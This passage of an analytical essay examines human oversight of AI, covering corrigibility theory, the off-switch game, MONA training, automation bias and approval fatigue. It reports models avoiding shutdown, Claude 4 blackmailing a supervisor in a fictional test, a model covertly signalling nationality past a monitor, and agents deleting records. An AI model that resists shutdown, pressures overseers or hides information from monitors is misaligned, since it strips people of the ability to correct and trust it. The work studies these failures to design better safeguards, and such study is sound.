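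Direct enhancement would change the person instead. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* describes two hypothetical women, both short-tempered and dishonest, who want to improve. Alison spends years reading, reflecting and practising. Beth takes a pill and immediately has the character that Alison ends up with. If Alison had noticed that being slow to anger was making her tolerate injustice, she could have changed course. Beth gets all the changes at once and can assess them only afterwards, with the attitudes the pill gave her.

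But Beth chose the pill. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) argues that such treatments sideline a person even when she consents, because they target her attitudes without going through her reasoning. This seems too strict. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017) recounts Douglas's example of a philanderer who avoids situations that tempt him. Doing so gives him no new argument for being faithful, but he has a good reason to do it. Taking a pill for an equally good reason could also be an exercise of judgment, provided that he could stop taking it and, while on it, could still see why he might want to stop.

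Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu describe a more extreme system for acting directly on people, the "God Machine". This computer predicts people's decisions and prevents those that would lead to atrocities. They argue in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) that it would leave people extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the restriction. Stopping a murder does not require the would-be murderer's consent. But the machine would have to be right about which decisions lead to atrocities, and someone whose decision it had blocked could not prove it wrong by acting differently.

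Danaher thinks advice may bypass people's reasoning more than direct enhancement does. A drug that increased a legislator's empathy could help her notice suffering she had overlooked, and she would then reason about it herself. An app that recommended how to vote might use data and calculations she could not follow, and the more she relied on it, the less she would practice moral judgment. He considers the app the greater threat to democracy, which depends on people understanding and contesting decisions.

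However, his comparison assumes that the drug works. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, expects little success from targeting moral emotions and considers education and general cognitive enhancement the only reliable methods. An adviser could also avoid some of Danaher's criticism by showing which value led it to rank an option first and what would change the ranking. Explanations would not stop people from becoming complacent, and as *Rage against the authority machines* (2024) points out, merely conforming to advice does not make someone a better moral agent. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) reports that scholars increasingly prefer advisers that question users and prompt reflection instead of issuing verdicts. These would be slower for routine choices, such as buying eggs at the supermarket in Giubilini and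 Savulescu's example.

### Persuasion that almost nobody refuses

A very persuasive adviser may leave people as little control as a device would, even though it uses only words. Suppose two medical AIs each persuade 98% of their patients to accept the treatment they recommend. As with the programmers who approve 97% of commands, this rate alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. Researchers could test the AIs by giving volunteers invented cases and having each AI argue for the worse treatment. If agreement fell to 30% with one AI but stayed at 96% with the other, the second AI would be persuading people regardless of the treatment's merits.

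Bublitz and Merkel's distinction classes both AIs as permissible, because conscious communication is indirect. They could condemn the second AI only for exploiting its listeners' weaknesses. Focquaert and Schermer's distinction also has trouble with the second AI. The listeners may think hard about what they hear, which looks like active involvement, but their effort makes almost no difference to what they conclude. Levy and Douglas can both treat this AI much like a brain stimulator, which seems right because it has largely determined the last step, even though each patient still takes it.

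Ligthart argues that people who choose to read the news or keep listening to someone's arguments at least implicitly accept being influenced by them. This is plausible for ordinary conversation, where people expect weak arguments to fail. It is much less plausible that patients have consented in this way to the influence of an AI that can win their agreement to either treatment. They have agreed only to listen, and they can't check what the AI is steering them towards in the way that a patient on an insulin loop can measure whether the device is keeping to the target she agreed to.

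## Corrigibility and the person who approves

A person who approves an AI agent's actions depends on the agent much as a patient depends on a persuasive medical adviser. Suppose a program that runs a city's water supply must ask an engineer before it changes the pressure in a district with a leak. She can refuse, but most of what she knows about the leak, the alternatives and the likely results comes from the program. If it words its requests to get her approval, that approval protects nobody. An off switch has the same weakness, because she will press it only if she believes something is wrong.

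*Corrigibility* is the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who decide on them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions for it. A corrigible system:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them
- repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers
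- preserves their power to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or creates other systems.

Most goals conflict with these conditions, because a system will usually achieve less of its goal if somebody changes the goal or switches the system off, so it gains by preventing both. The condition against manipulation links agents to advisers because it concerns the person rather than the machinery. An AI could keep its shutdown button working and obey every press, yet run indefinitely because it had convinced everyone that nothing was wrong.

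Soares and colleagues reject penalizing an AI for deceiving people, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They argue that the AI would still gain from its programmers' false beliefs, so it would search for ways of creating them that the penalty does not cover. An adviser penalized for lying, for example, could mislead people with carefully chosen truths.

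Rewarding the AI for shutting down is also difficult. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10 points. If shutting down on request earns only 4, the AI loses 6 whenever someone presses the shutdown button, so it gains by calming people's suspicions. If shutting down earns 15, the AI gains 5 from each press and may do something alarming to get people to press the button. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but gives the AI no reason to make sure its operators know enough to use the button well. Soares and colleagues found no scheme that met all their requirements.

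### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty can give an AI a reason not to interfere with its off switch. The AI in the paper tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the AI off.

Suppose an AI is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −8. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI waits for her approval and she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 3.2 is the average harm she prevents.

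Now suppose she decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, whether the action is good or bad. She then blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones:

Value of waiting = 6(1 − *e*) − 3.2*e* = 6 − 9.2*e*

This falls below 2.8 once *e* exceeds 3.2/9.2, or about 35%.

| What the AI does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Acts without asking | 2.8 |
| Waits for a perfect judge | 6.0 |
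| Waits for a judge who errs 10% of the time | 5.1 |
| Waits for a judge who errs 50% of the time | 1.4 |
| Waits for a judge who approves everything | 2.8 |

A judge who approves everything gives the same result as no judge. The AI loses nothing by asking her, so it might keep asking indefinitely, and the fact that it asks wouldn't be evidence that anyone was checking its requests.

In this example, blocking good actions also reduces the value of waiting more than allowing bad ones does. If the judge never blocks a good action but misses 90% of the bad ones, waiting is worth about 3.1, which is still enough to justify it. If she catches every bad action but blocks 60% of the good ones, the value falls to 2.4 and waiting is no longer worthwhile. An AI that calculated this way would defer to a careless overseer more readily than to an overcautious one.

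The incentive to wait weakens as the AI becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of a good action at 95%, acting at once is worth 9.1 and waiting for a perfect judge adds only 0.4, so waiting is no longer better once the judge errs about 4% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an AI should sometimes refuse to defer. For instance, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a confident AI with a mistaken idea of what people want would also refuse to defer to competent adults. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite problem, in which a very uncertain AI has a strong incentive to wait but is too inefficient to be useful.

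The AI cannot persuade the judge in this game. If it could, even an AI that aimed only to benefit her could gain by steering her. With a judge who errs half the time, waiting is worth 1.4, but talking her into approving everything would raise this to 2.8. Helping her judge perfectly would be worth 6, so the AI should prefer to inform her if it can. It has more reason to steer her when explanations are slow or she can't follow them, which is also when she is least able to notice the steering.

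### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) includes the person's judgment in its definition of control. Its example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends with it. The chatbot could avoid shutdown by shaping the conversation so that she never asks it to stop, or by opening a new chat window when she does.

They define *shutdown instructability*, a variant of corrigibility, by three conditions:

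- *Obedience*: the AI shuts down whenever the person requests it, and would do so even in situations where she never actually makes the request.
- *Vigilance*: the AI's behaviour ensures that she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, stopping it would be better than letting it continue.
- *Caution*: shutting the AI down does no harm on average.

An AI that meets all three is not harmful on average. If letting it continue would be worse than stopping it, the person asks it to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping.

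The vigilance condition rules out inappropriate influence. If the chatbot lied to keep the user talking when she would have been better off stopping, she would no longer be vigilant, and the chatbot would not meet the definition, however promptly it obeyed her. Caution prevents a different kind of pressure, in which an AI makes itself so indispensable that nobody dares to turn it off.

The definition still permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an AI that cures cancer but also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. Letting it continue is better than stopping it, so a vigilant person has no need to object. The AI could also influence the person's mood or preferences if it did enough good to compensate.

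They say that the definition also stops an AI from withholding information to avoid shutdown, but this protection is weaker than it sounds because vigilance depends on what the person knows. Suppose the AI in the off-switch example never reveals which actions are good. Each action is worth 2.8 on average, so a person with no other information is right to let the AI proceed and counts as vigilant. She is better off than with no AI, but an informative AI would have given her 6.

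An AI could also shut down at the right times without obeying anyone. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user's request, then does the opposite of what she asked because it has worked out what she really wants. The results are good, but she isn't in control. If she came to care mainly about being obeyed, the chatbot would fail her. Carey and Everitt prove that the AI's obedience and the user's vigilance protect her against such changes of mind, as long as the change doesn't make her less vigilant.

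Shutdown instructability depends on both the AI and the particular person overseeing it. The water program might have it with one engineer and lose it when a less attentive colleague takes over. Shutdown instructability also requires constant supervision, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge may be impractical. Building such an AI directly would require knowing what is good for the person, and developers who knew that could make it the AI's goal instead.

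### Approval in place of outcomes

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different basis for corrigibility. An *approval-directed* agent chooses the action that it predicts its overseer would rate most highly. The overseer considers the action before it happens, so her rating reflects the results she expects rather than the actual results.

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) argues that an approval-directed agent would shut down when its overseer presses the button simply because she wants it to. It wouldn't have to treat the press as new evidence, as in the off-switch game, or receive a carefully balanced reward. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives the extreme example of an agent that considers taking a user's brain apart to learn everything about her preferences, where the agent would need little intelligence to predict that she would disapprove.

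Christiano also expects small errors to shrink. An agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can still predict that she wants it to understand them better, so it will accept corrections and build successors that share her preferences more closely. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. In the off-switch approach, by contrast, he thinks a slight error about the person's values could make her and the AI adversaries.

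Yudkowsky doubts that corrigibility learned this way would last. By Christiano's account, he worries that an AI could seem corrigible while less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it applied the same principle with greater intelligence. Christiano replies that predicting whether a proposed action would mislead someone is easier than inventing a deceptive plan, and that more capable systems should be better at this prediction. He concedes that learned corrigibility cannot protect against failures of the learning itself.

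An agent that avoids what it predicts its overseer would object to will avoid deceiving her only if its description of the action reveals the deception. If it searches through many descriptions for the one she rates most highly, it may find one that misleads her. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), which revisits approval-directed agents for readers who doubt Christiano's training methods, warns that the idea sounds much simpler than it is.

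### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, while MONA counts only the immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

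Ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards

MONA: reward now + approval now

The approval must not depend on what the action turns out to cause. Under MONA, the feed in the earlier example would not learn to show provocative posts unless an overseer judged them useful in advance, because later clicks would not count.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made bad code look good. With MONA, it had a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

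In another setting, which involved loans, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality covertly through tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, and the monitor almost never flagged this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application had no effect on its decisions.

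The third setting was a simple grid on which a program was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Programs that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then scored twice, while a program trained with MONA did not.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan setting, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The model in training again learned to signal nationality through its tone, this time to the copy. Outcomes could also influence training if a company trained several MONA systems and kept whichever performed best. Selection had this effect in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

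Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes an AI's incentive to influence later steps and rewards. But the AI still gains by making the approver think well of its current action, so MONA doesn't prevent flattery or any other trick that works in a single step. The researchers recommend making steps small enough for people to evaluate.

MONA can also prevent good surprises, because it limits an AI to plans whose value someone can see beforehand. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the champion Lee Sedol initially looked like a blunder, and an overseer judging it in advance would probably have rejected it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because the harm those systems could do was limited. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 weaken that argument.

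The overseer in MONA gives her approval during training. The finished system may then act without asking anyone, so she influences what it learns to do but does not take the final action herself.

### What three designs assume about the overseer

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) and Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025) each propose a way to make AI accept correction, but the three methods rely on the overseer for different things.

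| Design | Why the AI defers | What the overseer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Nayebi | Deference outranks its other values | Refuse whenever refusing is better |
| Hudson | Avoiding correction earns it nothing extra | Notice when a correction is necessary |
| Overman and Bayati | Its incentives match hers | Learn when to pay attention |

Nayebi gives an AI five values in strict order: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. The values are weighted so that no success at the task can make up for failing to wait. The AI therefore defers even to a poor judge, unlike the AI in the off-switch game. If the judge in the earlier example errs 80% of the time, waiting has an average value of −1.4, so the AI is both corrigible and harmful. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent in general.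 To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that the human is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense and that shutdown does no harm on average.

His truthfulness value also has a gap, because an AI adviser that mentioned only the favourable facts would earn full marks as long as every sentence it said was true.

Hudson, who also proposed making forecasters compete, starts from an AI with any goal and changes its rewards. Suppose the AI earns 10 for finishing a task and loses 1 for unplugging its off switch, and there is a 50% chance that someone will order it to stop if the switch stays plugged in. Leaving the switch alone and obeying any order earns 5 on average, while unplugging the switch earns 9. Hudson adds an option to reject the order without penalty, which lets the AI finish the task and earn 10. The new reward for any action is what that action would have earned if the AI had rejected the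 order, plus a small bonus, say 0.1, if the AI accepts it. Leaving the switch alone and accepting the order now earns 10.1, while unplugging the switch earns at most 9.1.

Hudson's method works for any goal that does not itself include avoiding correction, and it should reduce performance only slightly. But he notes that it does not strictly discourage an action that prevents correction without using effort or resources, so he recommends making the correction channel hard to disrupt. That is possible with a switch but harder with a conversation, where a misleading sentence may take no more effort than an honest one. He also relies on the original goal to give the AI reason to keep people informed and make shutdown safe. Unlike MONA, his method keeps the AI's own long-term planning, so the AI may follow a plan that the overseer could stop but doesn't understand well enough to want to stop.

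In Overman and Bayati's game, the AI either acts or asks at each step, while the human either trusts it or pays attention. The human can change or stop an action only if the AI asks while she is paying attention. This rule represents situations where forcing an intervention is infeasible or too burdensome. Overman and Bayati prove that if the incentives of both sides fit together in a particular way, and asking carries a penalty, any extra independence that benefits the AI cannot harm the human. They regard these conditions as instructions for designers, not facts about people.

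In one test, a program learned efficient routes across a grid, and the researchers then added lava. The simulated human didn't know the destination and could only choose a random move that avoided the lava. Even so, the program learned to ask near danger, the human learned to intervene there, and the program reached its goal without entering the lava. An overseer can therefore be useful without understanding the whole plan, if she can recognise immediate danger. In a more realistic test, language models learned to ask before risky uses of software, such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. But another language model played the human, so the test doesn't show whether people would stay alert or approve requests out of habit.

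### Disputes over the problem itself

Some researchers doubt that shutdown is as hard to secure as this work assumes. The usual argument for the difficulty is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an AI may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that staying on could help one while harming others. The usual argument is especially weak for an AI whose actions would cause a global catastrophe, since the catastrophe would defeat many of its goals.

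Thorstad also examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which 13 models solved mathematics problems until they were told that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88–95% of the time. Telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that clearer instructions may solve much of the problem, and that proposed technical solutions have a high "safety tax" because they make models perform worse.

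This is a good reason not to treat every failure to shut down as resistance. But the experiment tests whether models obey a shutdown order, and Thorstad sets aside deception as a separate matter. An Anthropic test that he also describes is closer to the problem of influence, because the model put pressure on the person who controlled the shutdown instead of tampering with the switch. Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

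Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a correctly specified benevolent goal could lead to such pressure. An AI that aims to maximise human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may still gain by making sure nobody overrules it. Suppose it serves a million people, ten of whom can overrule it. Even if manipulating those ten destroyed all the value of their lives, total welfare would fall by only 0.001%. If the manipulation also removed a 1% chance that they would mistakenly end a project on which everyone's welfare depended, the AI would count it as a large gain.

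Clark limits the argument to an AI that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. An AI that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would lose that benefit by manipulating them, as in the off-switch game. He acknowledges that nobody knows how common AIs with settled goals will be. Clark identifies an incentive and doesn't predict how any particular system will behave, but he shows that good intentions toward people in general don't replace a rule against manipulating the few who approve.

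### When a person has to take the last step

An advisory system needs only part of corrigibility. Shutdown is usually easy because its user can stop reading, and it can't build a successor unless someone runs the code it writes. But it needs the condition against manipulation even more than an agent does, because all its effects on the world pass through people's decisions. LawZero designed its Predictor to meet this condition, whereas a chatbot trained on its users' approval has an incentive to manipulate them. Caution can matter for advisers too, since a hospital whose doctors can no longer diagnose patients without the software would struggle to stop using it.

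An agent can be corrigible without a person taking the final step each time. Soares and colleagues require only that people can correct the agent or turn it off. The user of an insulin pump keeps that power while the pump makes hundreds of adjustments a day. Whether that power is enough depends on how quickly people notice harm and how much of it they can undo.

Suppose that in the off-switch example someone always notices a bad action afterwards and repairs most of the damage, so that the loss is 1 instead of 8. Acting without asking then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, which is better than waiting for a judge who errs more than about 6% of the time. If nobody can repair the damage, acting without asking has an expected value of only 2.8, and waiting for a judge who errs 6% of the time nearly doubles it.

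Turning off an agent does not restore records it has deleted or remove a malicious package from systems that have already installed it. Claude models took actions like these during the 2026 security tests. A person has to decide beforehand whether to allow such actions, and the agent must not manipulate her decision.

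## Whether people with the last word use it

Even an honest adviser leaves people worse off if they overrule it at the wrong times. Suppose a program recommends whether to pay insurance claims, and 3% of its recommendations are wrong. A claims officer reads each one and makes the decision. She catches half of the program's errors, but she also rejects 4% of its correct advice. Out of 10,000 claims:

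- The program is wrong about 300. She catches 150 of these and lets 150 through.
- The program is right about 9,700. She overrules it on 388 of these.

That makes 538 wrong decisions, or 5.4%, compared with 3% if the company had simply followed the program.

The officer can still be worth having. She removes 150 errors and adds 388, so she does more good than harm if the errors she removes are, on average, more than about 2.6 times as bad as the ones she adds. This would easily be true if she removed refusals to pay for burnt-down houses and her own errors mostly delayed small payments by a week.

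If all errors are equally bad, she has to overrule more selectively, and she breaks even when she rejects about 1.5% of the correct advice. If the program were wrong only 1% of the time, she would break even at about 0.5%. People therefore have to be more selective when they check a better adviser, much as an AI in the off-switch game has less reason to wait for a poor judge once it is confident.

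### People and AI compared with either alone

Experiments suggest that people with AI advice often resemble this officer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23.

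The result depended on who was better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI outperformed the people. One likely explanation is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when advice about it is bad.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The same researchers' follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and draws on 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People and AI working together again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they still did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35, even though the AI was more capable than in the earlier experiments.

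This benchmark is demanding because researchers learn which of the two was better only after the experiment, and picking the higher of two noisy averages makes the winner look slightly better than it is. An organisation that has to choose in advance might pick the wrong one. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the follow-up, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of this themselves. For safety, the more serious limitation is that average performance is a poor guide to which errors people catch, since an officer who prevented every disaster but mishandled many small claims would count as a failure.

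People often do worse because they ignore good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recounts a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians, who had the last word, missed most of the benefit available to them.

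Government officials do not always defer to software either. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants. The experiments found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, however, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. A reviewer who did this would add errors that fall mostly on particular groups, and the total error rate would not show that pattern.

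### Following bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, studied an extreme form of it in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

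In the main experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot while solving puzzles, and another 121 worked without one. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

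People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident, although about half of its answers were false.

Another experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They overruled 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the control group. They also rejected fewer correct answers (8% compared with 12%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

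These are the two rates that the insurance example needs. If *e* is the share of advice that is wrong, the paid participants' overruling breaks even when:

0.423*e* = 0.078(1 − *e*)

This gives *e* ≈ 16%. People who overruled at these rates would do better to always follow an adviser that is wrong less often than that. For the control group, the figure is about 38%. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that people would overrule a more reliable adviser at the same rates, though they might well do so less. But it shows that reviewers can be both too trusting and too quick to object, so urging them to be more sceptical will not necessarily help.

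Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be rational, but they worry that people may not notice they are deferring. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts such deference with using a calculator, where the person hands over one operation and keeps control of the reasoning.

### Asking a chatbot what to do

Unlike puzzles, which have a correct answer, many of the questions people bring to chatbots depend on what they value. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier on 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed a moral judgment or a personal decision over to Claude.

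The potential for this was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some, users asked for complete messages to a partner or relative and instructions about when to send them, then apparently sent the messages unchanged. A few came back and expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

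Each of these users took the final step herself, since nothing happened until she pressed send. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference itself as harmful. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS loses nothing that matters to her, but someone who ends a relationship on a chatbot's verdict may have acted against her own values. Transcripts rarely reveal those values or what happened next, so the study mostly measures risk rather than harm. It found clear signs that a user had acted against her values in only about 1 in 5,500 conversations, probably an underestimate because people who regret something may not tell the chatbot.

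Users rated these conversations more positively than average. Ratings were much lower when users had visibly come to regret an action, but stayed high when they had adopted a false belief. A company that relies on ratings to check whether its users still make their own decisions will therefore miss those who have stopped without noticing.

### Approving commands all day

Programmers who supervise coding agents get the last word dozens or hundreds of times a day. The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported for its programming assistant doesn't measure how well they use it, because most commands are harmless. So Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one of the assistant's requests to each tester with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when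 it came after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands, regardless of session length.

Using the testers alongside the automated check would have added little. They caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 instead of 937. A second reviewer helps most by catching errors that the first one misses, but the testers did even worse on those commands than on the rest.

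Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not destroy anything of theirs, and programmers may be more careful with their own code. Even so, many programmers choose to give up the last word, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips all permission requests.

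Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The figures also don't show how often the check blocked harmless commands, and a check that blocked every command would catch every dangerous one. Gusto, a payroll company, reports that the check blocks something in about 10% of its sessions, which suggests that the check does not block commands indiscriminately.

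Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with the experiment, because a person who sees three requests a day, all of them important, is in a better position to judge them than one who sees three hundred.

### Losing the ability to disagree

A reviewer's skill can also decline if she relies on AI for long enough. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors at four Polish centres performed without this help after the centres had introduced it.

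Researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

However, the study did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so differences in the patients or the season may have affected the results. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors might have relaxed on the days without AI because they had got used to its help, a habit they could correct more easily than a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study that measured deskilling directly and treats this one as an early signal.

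If the effect is real, it matters most for errors that the AI does not flag. A doctor can look again at a spot the software has marked and decide that it is harmless, but when the software misses a growth, she has to find it with the same skill she uses when she works alone. If the claims officer's ability to catch errors fell by the same fifth, from 50% to 40%, she would let 180 wrong recommendations through instead of 150. The company would probably not notice, because it would learn of these errors only if someone complained.

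### Advice that people can check

Reviewers do better when good and bad advice are easy to tell apart, and mathematics is the most favourable case. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics. About 45% of them came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. This check doesn't depend on anyone staying attentive, and it lets readers rely on a proof that would take them months to follow. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

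The computer confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this is the statement she cares about. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A careless version in Lean would let the numbers be zero, which would make it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

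No proof of a false statement will pass Lean's check, so a true statement that is weaker than the advertised one is more misleading. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and a mathematician who knows Lean can usually see the difference by reading the Lean statement.

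Reading the statement can itself be a large job. The AI company Axiom has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics. The definitions needed to state the theorem take about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Checking the definitions is still far less work than checking the proof.

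A policy forecast can be hard to check, even after the decision is made. Suppose an AI tells a city council that a charge on driving downtown will cut traffic by 12% within five years. Councillors can check its calculations, its sources and whether similar charges worked elsewhere, but not whether their own drivers will respond in the same way. If they reject the charge, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. If they adopt it and traffic falls by 12%, the fall may have had another cause, such as a recession.

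The adviser's record would not help the councillors much either. An AI that gets 97% of such forecasts right has a 74% chance of being right ten times in a row, and one that gets 90% right has a 35% chance. Ten straight successes, which might take decades to collect, would be only modest evidence that the councillors have the better adviser. In the meantime, they would decide mostly by how convincing the forecast sounds.

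But making advice easy to check is not enough. Anyone can check the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in seconds by adding two numbers, yet people followed four out of five wrong answers to puzzles like it. Lean protects its users partly because the check runs automatically. Where developers can't automate a check, they can at least make the person do part of the work before seeing the recommendation. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI improved people's performance more when the two handled different parts of a task, and also when the AI explained itself. These are correlations across very different experiments, so they suggest designs to test but don't prove that either works.

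### What the law counts as a human decision

Several laws depend on whether a person has really made a decision, and their tests for this differ. Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends stopping a family's payments, and a caseworker confirms the recommendation with a click.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, all with safeguards. A caseworker's click to approve an automated decision would not be enough to avoid the rule, because guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and excludes token gestures.

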